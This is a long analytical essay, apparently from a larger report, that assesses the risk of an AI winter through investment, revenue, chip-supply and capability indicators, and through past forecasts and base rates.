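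As with compute, METR saw no evidence that methods or data would become important obstacles in the next 12 months. But it changed its view of the possible obstacles several times during the assessment and has no confidence in this conclusion, Infobae reports. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of the obstacles, thezvi notes, so the part of the report most relevant to a winter is the hardest for outsiders to check.

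A laboratory that cuts its payroll loses human researchers, but it can keep using trained models as automated researchers for as long as it has the compute to run them. That compute has to come from the same stock of chips used for experiments, training and serving customers. Vihan Jain, who leads work on recursive self-improvement at Google DeepMind, described a team that asked for an allocation of the model Argon instead of raw chips. The request shows that researchers value the model's help, but in a winter each such choice would leave fewer chips for experiments.

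Automated research is also risky to rely on as protection because its failure could itself bring on a winter. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, has described the industry's spending as a bet on recursive self-improvement and admitted that current revenue cannot justify it, according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*. If the bet succeeds, investors will have a strong reason to keep funding AI, and a winter becomes less likely. If it fails, they may withdraw just when laboratories have found that automated research cannot make up for the lost funding. Automated research would be most useful in a winter with another cause, such as a recession or a credit crisis.

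### Progress that users would still notice

Users and laboratories experience progress at different times. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) describes a year in which the longest measured time horizon rose from 41 minutes to 2 hours 53 minutes. Yet OpenAI was finding that improvements to its models hardly mattered to the average ChatGPT user, because the existing models already answered that user's questions well enough. The gains showed mainly in coding agents, which most people never used.

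Use of machine learning could keep growing after the frontier stalls, because organisations take time to use the abilities that models already have. Even at Google DeepMind, which builds leading models, staff handed only 11.9% of proposed code changes entirely to an agent in September 2026, up from 7.5% in April. Delegating some of the rest would require better models, but some probably requires better tests, clearer instructions and tools that give an agent access to the right information, all of which software teams can build without a new model.

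Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported that in the four weeks after engineers received Argon, they submitted code 30% more often and had to reverse about a third fewer changes. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* points out that these figures cannot show how much of the improvement came from AI or whether it will last. But they suggest that a new tool can change everyday work within weeks, so a team that adopted today's best tools a few years late could still see a large improvement during an AI winter.

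The cost of running a model of a given ability would probably keep falling too. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year as it did the year before, the cost of running an unchanged model falls by 29% in one year and by 64% in three. Developers can also train smaller models to match older, larger ones. If that also halved the computing needed for the same work each year, the two savings together would cut the cost to less than a twentieth after three years. Progress in making models smaller would slow along with research, but better chips alone would make many uses affordable that are too expensive now.

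Prices might not follow costs at first. A supplier that had been using investors' money to sell below cost would have to charge more or cut its service, while cheap chips from bankrupt data centres would push prices down. Open-weight models would limit how much suppliers could charge, because any company with suitable chips can offer them.

Cheaper computing can sometimes substitute for a better model by making repeated attempts affordable. If an agent succeeds on 30% of attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts help a software team only if the team can tell which one worked, for example by running automatic tests. They don't help with a task the agent always fails.

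## Signs that a slowdown may be coming

A fall in investment would take time to affect AI models, so some signs should appear well before progress slows. First, investors would become reluctant to fund AI. Companies would then plan less spending, chip makers would sell fewer chips, and laboratories would train smaller models than they had intended. Results on tests of ability would change last. Early signs give more warning but are less reliable, because share prices often fall without affecting research.

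As of late 2026, investors have become more cautious and the largest technology companies are running short of spare cash, but spending, chip sales and models' measured ability are still rising quickly.

### Capital expenditure

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company Alphabet publish their capital expenditure every quarter and forecast it for the year. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their combined spending in the third quarter of 2026 at more than $210 billion, up 84% from a year earlier. Their forecasts for the year total $720 billion to $740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January.

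The companies expect to spend more in 2027 but have not given figures. TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) quotes Alphabet's finance chief as expecting a significant increase, and Amazon's chief executive expects to spend "meaningfully more". The often-repeated $1 trillion figure is an outside forecast, which Fitzgerald considers likely. Bank of America's estimate is higher, at $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

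Spending of $1 trillion would be a record, but growth would have slowed. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, so spending has grown by roughly 71% a year since then. A rise from $730 billion to $1 trillion would be 37%. In the earlier example of an installed stock of chips, compute grew 2.5-fold a year because spending grew 79%. If spending grew 37%, compute would grow 2.1-fold, and the doubling time for the time horizon would lengthen from seven months to almost nine. A mild slowdown could therefore begin in a year of record spending, so the growth rate of spending is a better warning sign than the total.

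Spending would have to fall much further to count as an AI winter. If these four companies represent the whole industry, half of $730 billion is $365 billion a year, or about $91 billion a quarter. None of them has forecast anything close to that.

Capital expenditure can also fall for reasons unrelated to confidence. In October Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion because other firms were late delivering data-centre capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Company totals also include spending on things other than AI. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for only about two-thirds of the company's capital expenditure in the third quarter.

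Long contracts can keep spending high after enthusiasm has faded. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases. A company losing confidence would probably stop signing new contracts before it cut current spending, so a fall in new commitments should be the earlier sign. But adding up different companies' commitments would be misleading. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend nearly $900 billion, and some of that may pay for data centres that cloud companies have already counted in their own plans.

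### AI revenue

Revenue shows how much of this spending customers are ready to pay for. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI's sales were $10 billion, up from $6.7 billion in the previous quarter, according to figures from The Information cited in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026). Together, the two companies' revenue equaled about 13% of the four large technology companies' capital spending that quarter.

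That comparison is too harsh, because the companies will use what they bought for years. Google puts about 65% of its infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and the rest into data centres that last 7 to 40 years. If all four companies divide their spending this way and the buildings last 20 years on average, $730 billion of purchases adds about $90 billion to their annual costs, before electricity and staff. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* gives expected 2026 revenue of $53 billion for Anthropic and $35 billion for OpenAI, a total of $88 billion.

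So the revenue of the two leading developers roughly matches the yearly cost of equipment bought in 2026 alone. The four companies have other AI customers too. Revenue rose by 103% at Google Cloud, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 39% at Amazon Web Services. But AI developers are among the biggest customers of these cloud businesses, so adding cloud revenue to the developers' revenue would count some of the money twice.

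The four companies will buy more equipment in 2027, so revenue has to keep growing fast. Goldman Sachs, which led Anthropic's first public share sale and so had a reason to be optimistic, projects that Anthropic will take in $636 billion in 2030, which requires growth of about 86% a year. William Blair, a bank with no part in the sale, forecasts $414 billion, or growth of about 67% a year. OpenAI's own target of $446 billion would require about 89% a year. Growth below roughly 70% a year would be a warning, since even the more cautious forecast for Anthropic requires nearly that much.

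Anthropic's fastest growth may already be over. The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO* describes executives reassuring investors after revenue growth slowed in the third quarter. Even so, the company earned more in that quarter than in the previous six months.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of demand. Anthropic counts the full price of certain sales through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales (Financial Express, *Anthropic vs OpenAI*, 2026). Price cuts can also hold revenue down while use grows. OpenAI has offered business customers discounts to undercut Anthropic. Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor, prefers to count tokens, the pieces of text that models process. Revenue also depends heavily on a few large customers, and especially on the software engineers who work for them. If those engineers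 switched to cheaper models, as many have begun to do, a leading developer could lose a lot of revenue even if total use of AI didn't fall.

### Cash, debt and money from suppliers

Free cash flow is the cash a company earns from its operations minus its capital expenditure. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow at about $62 billion for the twelve months to September, down from $209 billion a year before. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

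Alphabet spent 121% of its operating cash flow on capital expenditure that quarter and sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). A European fine and a large inventory bill also reduced its cash flow. Meta's free cash flow was negative for the first time in more than ten years. Portfolio's *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Meta started selling about $35 billion of ordinary and convertible preferred shares and plans to sell up to $60 billion more, probably from early 2027.

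AI spending is more sensitive to investors' opinions when companies fund it by selling shares or bonds. A company that pays for data centres out of its profits can ignore a fall in its share price for years, but if it has to get the money from investors, a fall in their confidence makes every new data centre more expensive.

Credit ratings measure the same risk from the lenders' side. In July, Moody's estimated that the four companies, together with Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, had about $460 billion of direct debt. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026) describes the four largest companies' balance sheets as "rock-solid". Oracle is much weaker. S&P Global had just downgraded it to one notch above junk, and many funds are not allowed to hold junk-rated bonds. Another downgrade would be an early sign of trouble, though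 mainly for companies that already depend on borrowing.

Some of the money comes from the suppliers themselves. Nvidia has promised to cover up to $118 billion if other companies fail to pay, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports. Of this, $105 billion supports an Ohio data-centre campus that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases. Nvidia also has $32 billion of agreements that entitle it to part of smaller cloud companies' rental income. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, AMD and other suppliers agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares, and Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom expressed interest in buying Meta shares.

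When a supplier finances its customers, its sales partly reflect its own willingness to take risks. If one of those customers failed, Nvidia could lose a buyer and owe money on its guarantee at the same time, leaving it less able to support the others. The sums are manageable for now, since Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in a single quarter and less than two quarters' profit at that rate would cover every guarantee. But a downturn that made the guarantees fall due could also reduce Nvidia's profits.

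### Share prices and the fund-manager survey

Share prices react within hours, and in October they fell even for some companies whose AI sales were growing. Alphabet's shares fell about 12% on October 29, their worst day ever, although its cloud revenue had doubled. Amazon's shares also fell after it reported heavy cash use and weaker advertising growth than analysts had expected, according to CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). Microsoft's shares rose after Azure's growth pleased investors.

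Investors were nervous about AI in November, but they had not given up on it. The Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies dominated by technology, lost more than 4% that month. It ended nearly 14% below its October peak but still 7% higher than at the start of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026). A group of chip shares fell 27% between early October and mid-November, then recovered some of the loss, rising more than 9% in a single week. Also in November, Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, which valued the company at $1.8 trillion.

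Much of the fall may have had little to do with AI models. Alphabet's search revenue grew less than analysts had expected, and the company lost money on its stake in SpaceX. Investors also expected the US central bank to raise interest rates in December, which tends to lower the share prices of companies whose profits are expected far in the future. Asianet Newsable's *Wall Street Struggles in November Amidst Cooling Artificial Intelligence* (2026), citing The New York Times, mentions doubts about AI's profits and financing costs.

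Bank of America asks fund managers about these worries each month. Between November 6 and 12, the share who said that companies were investing too much exceeded the share who said "too little" by 38 percentage points, the highest figure in the survey's history. The managers also cut their holdings of technology shares by the most since June 2006, according to Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades* (2026). On average, they still held more technology shares than a neutral portfolio would.

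In the same survey, 52% expected at least one hyperscaler, a company that runs data centres on the largest scale, to announce a cut in capital expenditure within six months. In October, 30% had expected this, according to Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה*. A cut of any size at one company would count. If each of five companies had an independent 14% chance of announcing a cut, the chance of at least one would be 53%, although most of them would probably keep spending. Microsoft had already lowered its forecast slightly because of late deliveries, and another such change could fulfil the prediction without any loss of confidence.

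Only 3% of the survey's 169 investors predicted a recession, according to CNA's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (2026). Investors' worries have not predicted spending well so far. Asianet Newsable's *BofA Survey Finds Most Fund Managers Now Worried About Overinvestment* reported that most managers in the same survey a year earlier already believed companies might be overinvesting, but the four companies then increased their quarterly spending by 84%. Investors' opinions matter more now that three of the four companies are spending more cash than they earn.

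### Chips, memory and power

Chip sales show how much compute companies are adding. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the quarter that ended on October 25, 110% more than a year earlier. It has raised its forecast of total revenue growth for the next financial year from about 70% to 75%.

Sales to the largest cloud companies grew 71%, while sales to smaller cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses grew 195% and made up 44% of the total. The capital expenditure of the four large companies therefore leaves out some of the fastest-growing spending. It also leaves out some of the riskiest, because smaller cloud companies have less profit to fall back on and depend more on lenders or on Nvidia.

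Chip sales should fall several months before machine-learning progress slows. Nvidia's largest customers took only about a month to put its newest systems to work, but experiments and training take longer. Nvidia's purchases from its own suppliers are an even earlier sign, because they reflect how many chips it expects to make. It has committed to buying $390 billion of parts and manufacturing capacity, up from $279 billion three months before, with $203 billion due in its next financial year. Those expectations could be wrong, and if customers disappeared, Nvidia would be left with parts it could not use.

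A shortage could slow progress even if investors were eager to spend. Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026) reported in April that Samsung expected the gap between supply and demand for AI memory to widen in 2027. Nvidia has been absorbing higher component costs to keep its promises to existing customers, and plans to change its prices in the next financial year. If higher prices meant that a dollar bought only 1.2 times as much computing as the year before, instead of 1.4 times, then with $1 trillion of spending in 2027 the installed stock in the earlier example would grow 1.9-fold. A seven-month doubling time would lengthen to about ten months. Spending would still have risen by more than a third, so this slowdown would not be an AI winter.

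Power is harder to track than chips because the companies publish no comparable quarterly figure for it. Data-centre delays are a rough substitute, although construction problems or a lack of chips can delay a site as easily as the lack of a grid connection. Power also has the longest lead time. Meta will not start leasing two large data-centre projects in Texas and Louisiana until 2028 and 2029, so cancelling a site today might not affect the supply of compute for two or three years.

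The price of renting AI chips can help distinguish a shortage from a loss of demand. Rental prices should rise if companies buy fewer chips because they cannot get them. If companies buy fewer because customers have left, chips will stand idle and rental prices should fall faster than they normally do as newer chips arrive. Microsoft's October revision looks like the result of a shortage, since customers were still waiting for capacity.

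### Deliberate limits

Laboratories or governments could also slow AI on purpose. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Laboratories would agree on the limits and have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. In December Transformer described three proposals in the US Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast abilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

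None of these proposals is in force, but if one took effect, the financial signs would give little warning. Laboratories might train powerful models without releasing them, while existing models kept earning money and companies kept buying chips to serve customers. A software team would see new models arrive less often, or improve less, even though AI investment had not fallen.

A limit could still lead to a winter later, because investors who are paying for much more capable models might withdraw if a law kept those models off the market. Voluntary limits are hard to interpret from outside, because a laboratory that has run out of ideas could describe its lack of progress as caution.

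### Measures of ability

The time horizon is the most direct measure of a slowdown. As of METR's November update, it was still doubling about every 3.6 months, faster than the earlier trend of every seven months.

A team that waits for clear evidence from time horizons will learn of a slowdown about a year after it starts, and later if laboratories hold back their newest models. Suppose the doubling time returned from 3.6 months to seven. After six months, the horizon would be 1.8 times as long instead of 3.2 times. That difference is less than a factor of two, and METR's change of tasks in January alone moved some models' estimates by more than half. After a year, the horizon would be 3.3 times as long instead of ten times, which would be hard to mistake for noise.

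Composite indices combine many benchmarks into one score, so a single odd result matters less. Two such indices show no slowdown. On the index that METR used, Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and Google DeepMind's own index showed no significant change in pace. An index can still mislead if its makers replace old tests with different kinds of tests, or if developers train their models to do well on the tests it includes.

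Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models, as METR had at Anthropic, can notice a slowdown months before customers do. But they need the company's permission, and a company whose progress had stalled would have little reason to grant it.

Users often judge progress by comparing a new model with the one before it, which can mislead them when developers change how often they release models. If ability rises by 12 points a year on some scale, each model will improve on the last by 6 points with two releases a year, but by only 2 points with six. With six releases, each new model will seem disappointing even though progress is just as fast. Dividing the gain by the number of months since the last release corrects for this. Comparisons should also be between models of the same class, since a developer may release a small, cheap model that was never meant to beat its best one.

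### How a saturated benchmark imitates a slowdown

Researchers call a benchmark saturated once the best systems make almost no errors on it. But scores start to level off well before then.

Suppose models' odds of answering correctly double every six months. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a score of 50% means odds of 1 and a score of 80% means odds of 4.

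| Months | Odds of a correct answer | Score | Gain since the last test | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 50% | – | 50% |
| **6** | 2 | 67% | 17 points | 33% |
| **12** | 4 | 80% | 13 points | 20% |
| **18** | 8 | 89% | 9 points | 11% |
| **24** | 16 | 94% | 5 points | 6% |
| **30** | 32 | 97% | 3 points | 3% |

By assumption the improvement never slowed, even though the shrinking gains, from 17 points to 3, make it look as if it did. The share of wrong answers is a better guide, because by the end it halves at almost every test. For a user who has to check a model's work, going from 94% to 97% correct means half as many mistakes to find.

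A benchmark's error rate can stop falling because some of its official answers are wrong, even if models are still improving. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score only 95%. Once models reach that score, the benchmark can't show whether progress is rapid or has stopped.

The same arithmetic can make steady progress appear to speed up. As the odds double repeatedly from 1/32 to 1, the score rises from 3% to 6%, 11%, 20%, 33% and 50%. Each gain is bigger than the last, although the pace hasn't changed. A new and very difficult benchmark will therefore tend to show accelerating progress in its early years and slowing progress in its last ones. Scores between about 20% and 80% give the most reliable picture of the pace.

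Measuring time horizons reduces the problem of saturation, because evaluators can add longer tasks, but does not eliminate it. METR warned about measurements above 16 hours because its tasks had saturated, so a flat line on those tasks would not have been evidence of a slowdown.

### The argument that AI is a bubble

Critics such as the technology writer Ed Zitron argue that AI is a bubble. They say companies are spending far more than they will ever earn from customers, and can continue only while investors and suppliers keep funding them. Negative free cash flow, share sales and Nvidia's guarantees all fit this account.

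The fund manager Dan Niles makes a related case about the two leading developers, which he sees facing more price competition, slower revenue growth and falling operating margins while their commitments are enormous. There is also little proof that customers are benefiting, and those who see no benefit may eventually stop paying. Analysts at Goldman Sachs found that about two-thirds of executive teams at major US companies discussed AI on their latest earnings calls, but most gave no specific evidence that it had made them more productive.

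Defenders of the spending reply that customers are buying as much as suppliers can deliver, and Nvidia, like Microsoft, reports more demand than it can meet. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers paying at an annual rate of at least $100,000 in September, up from about 950 a year before, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Eyes $1.4 Trillion IPO, but Can AI Growth Justify the Cost?* (2026). Its operating loss for the first nine months of the year fell from $5.22 billion in 2025 to $1.26 billion in 2026, or from about two dollars per dollar of revenue to four cents. About $94 billion of the company's $104 billion net loss came from changes in the value of financial instruments and used no cash.

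These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody wants to pay for AI. They are also evidence against a long-term fall in Anthropic's margins, though a recent drop might not show up in a nine-month total. Meta's results fit the critics' account better. Its revenue rose 26% in the third quarter while its costs rose 68%, which halved its operating margin from 40% to 20% (Meta, 2026). The company admits that its AI agent, Muse, is expensive to run and expects to make it more than ten times as efficient within a year.

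The claim that demand exceeds supply comes from companies that sell chips and computing, which weakens it. Demand also depends on price. If developers sell below cost, or suppliers help customers pay, some of that demand will disappear when the support ends.

The two sides disagree mostly about whether revenue can grow fast enough to pay for long commitments. Under the most optimistic forecasts, Anthropic and OpenAI would take in almost $1.1 trillion in 2030. If their revenue instead grew 30% a year, which would be excellent in most industries, it would reach about $250 billion. That would be nearly three times what they expect for 2026, but less than a quarter of the optimistic forecasts.

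So the critics could be right about the investments and wrong about the technology. The evidence for a funding problem has grown stronger since the summer, mainly because three very profitable companies now spend more cash than they earn. Measures of ability show no comparable sign of trouble, but that is little reassurance about the years ahead, because ability would be the last thing to change if funding fell.

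### Thresholds and lead times

The thresholds and lead times below are rough judgements. They assume laboratories need several months to turn new chips into a tested model, and companies need a few quarters to change their spending plans. A single sign means little, but falling revenue growth followed by lower spending forecasts and weaker chip sales would be a serious warning.

| Indicator | Value in late 2026 | Warning threshold | Likely lead over a slowdown |
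|---|---|---|---|
| **Fund-manager survey** | Net 38% say companies overinvest | None on its own; matters if spending forecasts also fall | One to two years, with false alarms |
| **Share prices** | Nasdaq-100 nearly 14% below its peak | A fall that makes companies cancel share sales | One to two years, with false alarms |
| **Free cash flow of four companies** | $62 billion over 12 months | Below zero over 12 months, with lenders demanding much higher rates | One to two years |
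| **Revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI** | $27 billion a quarter | Growth below 70% a year | One to two years |
| **Capital expenditure of four companies** | $210 billion a quarter, up 84% in a year | Growth below 40% for a mild slowdown; under $91 billion a quarter for a winter | About a year |
| **Nvidia's data-centre sales** | Up 110% in a year | Two quarters of decline while chip rental prices fall unusually fast | Six months to a year |
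| **Deliberate limits** | Proposals only | A law or binding agreement that caps ability | From none to two years |
| **Time horizon** | Doubling about every 3.6 months | Doubling time above seven months for a year | None |

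## How often warnings of a winter have been right, and how to put a probability on one

Researchers and journalists have repeatedly warned of an AI winter since 2018, but so far none has followed. The 1984 panel, by contrast, described a collapse that began three years later. Its speakers were less confident than some who have given warnings since, but they knew more about the product investors were paying for.

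### The 1984 panel

McDermott thought his worst case was unlikely, and two of the other speakers expected something milder. The panel accurately described what could go wrong but poorly estimated how likely it was.

The warning's evidence came from inside the field. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cites a Fortune article from the year of the warning in which Minsky and Schank argued that expert systems mostly relied on 20-year-old programming techniques, which cheaper computers had merely made practical. If so, companies were buying products based on old ideas that were nearly exhausted, and much better products would require new ideas. The trouble that customers later had with expert systems suggests that the critics were right to focus on the techniques.

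### Self-driving cars and the warnings of 2018 to 2020

In May 2018, the AI researcher Filip Piekniewski published a widely read warning, *AI winter is well on its way*. His main evidence came from self-driving cars. Tesla had not made its promised coast-to-coast drive, Nvidia's test car could not go ten miles without a person taking over, and an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

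Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* added a calculation by Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon. To launch in the early 2020s, developers would have to cut the number of human interventions by more than 60% every year, but the number was falling by 20% in some years and less than 10% in others. A thousandfold reduction takes seven and a half years at 60% a year and 31 years at 20%.

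Piekniewski also argued that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, did not improve much with scale. He said image-recognition models had gained little from using up to 100 times as much compute as AlexNet. He thought extra compute helped little without far more data, which in practice only simulated games could supply.

His third kind of evidence was fading enthusiasm. The well-known researcher Andrew Ng posted 0.80 tweets a day in 2016 but 0.26 in early 2018. However, Ng's rate had also halved between 2014 and 2015, so the same measure would have given a false alarm three years earlier.

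Other researchers shared some of these doubts. In October 2018 Piekniewski's follow-up, *AI winter – update*, quoted François Chollet, the creator of the Keras programming library. Chollet thought progress was the slowest in five years, although about 100 times as many people were working on deep learning as in 2014. In January 2020, the BBC's *Researchers: Are we on the cusp of an 'AI winter'?* quoted Verena Rieser of Heriot-Watt University on "a general feeling of plateau". Neil Lawrence of Cambridge disagreed and thought AI was still in its "wonder years".

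No winter followed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts corporate AI investment at $80 billion in 2018 and $361 billion in 2021. Piekniewski was right that self-driving cars would be late, but investors did not treat them as a test of AI in general. His argument about scale came from image recognition, where the main benchmark was nearly solved, so it could no longer show large gains. The enormous amount of text on the internet gave language models the data he thought was missing. Four months after the BBC article, OpenAI presented GPT-3, which showed how much such models gained from scale.

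*AI Winter Sets In* (2019) gave a more accurate assessment. It found little sign of a winter because AI was already earning substantial revenue and depended less on government money than it had at the time of the earlier collapses.

Piekniewski did not say when his predicted AI winter would come or how severe it would be. He compared it to a stock-market crash, which is almost certain to come at some point but impossible to time. He also called hype a lagging indicator, so sold-out conferences were not evidence against his forecast. Nothing in the following years could have proved it wrong.

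*Another AI Winter*, a forecast from December 2019 covering roughly the next five years, gave a 10% chance of a clear decline in AI, a 40% chance of clearly no decline and a 50% chance of an ambiguous result. AI investment rose from $103 billion in 2019 to $253 billion in 2024 but fell by 44% between 2021 and 2023, so people could still argue about whether there was clearly no decline.

### Eden's forecast and Grunewald's 5%

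In early 2023 William Eden argued in a Twitter thread that another winter was coming because AI systems were too unreliable for the most valuable work, a shortage of compute would stop them getting much better, and they would not earn enough. Grunewald replied in *The Prospect of an AI Winter* and put the chance of a winter by 2030 at 5%.

Grunewald argued that people judge AI by the hardest things it can do, where it often fails, and overlook older abilities that have become reliable. In an earlier test, GPT-3 was given worked examples and sorted none of 50 ten-number lists correctly. When Grunewald tried the same task on ChatGPT, it sorted all five of his lists correctly. He attributed the delays to self-driving cars to the number of separate skills that driving requires. If a journey needed 100 skills and each worked 99% of the time, only 37% of journeys would go without a mistake. In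 many uses of language models, errors matter less because a person can correct them before they do harm.

On cost, Eden argued that a ChatGPT query cost three to five times as much as a web search. Grunewald expected better chips to close that gap in three to six years. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue has since shown that customers will pay for much more than a substitute for search, but it has not yet shown that the industry can recover its spending.

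Eden doubted that the world's compute would grow more than another hundredfold, and that claim is still open. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, as in the earlier example of installed chips, a hundredfold increase takes five years, so the world would not reach that limit until about 2028.

Neither forecast has failed, since Eden gave no date and Grunewald's period has not ended. So far events favour Grunewald, as investment rose 26% in 2024 and 130% in 2025. That growth also counts against the roboticist Rodney Brooks's January 2024 advice, "Get your thick coats now", which appears in IFLScience's *The AI Winter Is Coming in 2024, a Top Scientist Predicts*. Brooks had written only that there "may be" another winter, which the headline turned into a prediction.

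### Whether past hype should lower present forecasts

Muehlhauser examined whether AI's history of exaggeration is a reason to discount current predictions. He read several histories of the field and traced famous predictions to their original sources. Most of these predictions were about machines with human-level intelligence, not about funding.

He found one real peak of such hype, from 1956 to 1973, and concluded that later writers often exaggerate it. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do", but he also expected people to keep an economic advantage in flexible manual work and face-to-face services. Life magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected human-level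 systems within 20 years and 42% thought they would take more than 50.

The hype of the early 1980s was mostly about selling expert systems. Muehlhauser knew of only three published predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. So there is one clear case in the history of leading researchers expecting human-level AI far too soon, and a separate case of companies expecting too much from a product. Today's boom involves promises about both human-level AI and products.

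Muehlhauser guesses that he might have been fooled himself after less than 15 hours of study, but that after more than 40 he would probably have agreed with sceptics such as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. He was particularly impressed by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose 1965 criticism of AI's methods he considers largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. He admits that hindsight makes this easy to believe.

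His findings support only a small general discount for past hype. A specific argument about what current methods cannot do deserves more weight, although Piekniewski's specific argument about scale was wrong.

### Why two winters make a poor base rate

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable cases. If AI began with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 and has had two winters in 70 years, the chance that one begins in any four-year period, such as 2027 to 2030, is

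1 − (1 − 2/70)^4 ≈ 11%

But Haigh's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, counts only one winter and dates it to the 1990s and early 2000s. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, whom Muehlhauser cites, used the word "boomtimes" for 1975 to 1985, which includes most of the supposed first winter. Counting one winter instead of two gives a result of 6%. If the collapse of machine translation in 1966 counts as a third, the result is 16%.

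Even if everyone agreed that there have been two AI winters, the chance of another would remain very uncertain. If winters begin at random and at a constant rate, two in 70 years gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 34% for the chance of one starting within a given four-year period.

Winters probably do not begin at random, since they follow booms. Counting booms could give a rate of two out of two, because the booms of the 1960s and 1980s both ended in a loss of funding. That rate does not help predict when a winter will begin, and the present boom has already lasted since about 2012. The main funders have also changed from government agencies to some of the world's most profitable companies.

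Grunewald's 5% is low compared with the roughly 18% that two winters in 70 years would imply for the seven years he was forecasting. He justified the lower number by how well AI was already working, but his definition of a winter requires only one bad year of investment, which can happen even when the technology works well. One reader of his post put the chance of such a fall in investment above 30%.

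### Separate probabilities for a market fall, a winter and a slowdown

Questions on prediction platforms are mostly about share prices. On Manifold, where people bet play money, *Will the AI bubble pop by X date?* resolves to yes if a fund that holds the shares of seven large technology companies falls by "35% or more within a period of 10 consecutive trading days". In May 2026 bettors gave this a 20% chance by the end of 2026 and 41% by the end of 2027. A fund that lost 5% a month for two years would fall by 71% without meeting the test.

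Manifold's *AI bubble pops in 2026?* has a much looser test, which includes "a sustained 20%+ decline from peak valuations" over three months, yet its probability in March was only 25%. The small difference between the two probabilities suggests that neither is precise.

Other questions depend on how people describe events. Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028* requires at least three major news outlets to call the event a burst, a crash or something equivalent. Manifold's *Will there be an AI bubble before 2030?* depends on a "general consensus among economists that markets significantly overvalued AI companies", and stood at 65% in April. Polymarket's question, which people bet on with real money, requires that "the AI industry experiences an industry downturn by the specified date", according to CryptoSlate's *AI bubble burst in 2026?*. Orrery's *The market moved* gives a July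 price of 22% for the end of 2026, after the price rose 5.4 points in one day. It lists a trading volume of only $2,500, so a few people could have moved the price.

None of these questions is about whether annual AI investment will halve. Forecasters on the platform Metaculus come closer by predicting "total annual investment (in 2021 USD) in AI companies in the world". Their figure for 2032 is $1.94 trillion, which appears beside an older question about an "AI winter index" by Anthony (2018). But even with a high central forecast for 2032, investment could fall sharply before then.

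Investment data also make a winter hard to identify, because a revision can remove a near-winter from the record or create one. The 2022 edition of the *AI Index* put 2021 investment at $176 billion, according to the background to a question on Good Judgment Open, but the 2026 edition puts it at $361 billion. The 2026 edition also shows investment rising by a third from 2014 to 2015, whereas Grunewald's figures showed a 49% fall.

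Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026) leaves out capital expenditure and publicly traded companies, and single large deals can cause spikes in the series. Anthropic's initial public offering should raise the 2026 total, after which its spending and fundraising should drop out of the series. Investment could therefore seem to collapse in 2027 while the largest companies were still buying more chips.

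The threshold for a halving has also risen. Investment reached $582 billion in 2025, so a fall to $291 billion would now count, even though that is more than the total for 2024, a year nobody regarded as a winter. A probability of 10% to 25% for a halving in at least one year before the end of 2030 therefore seems easier to defend than 5%. A fall that lasted several years would be less likely.

A slowdown needs its own estimate. Manifold's *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?* comes close to providing one, but it covers only a slowdown that people cause on purpose. It requires both significant action to pause AI development and "an apparent pause in increasing AI capabilities of at least 12 months". In September 2025, the market's probability of this happening by 2031 was 24%.

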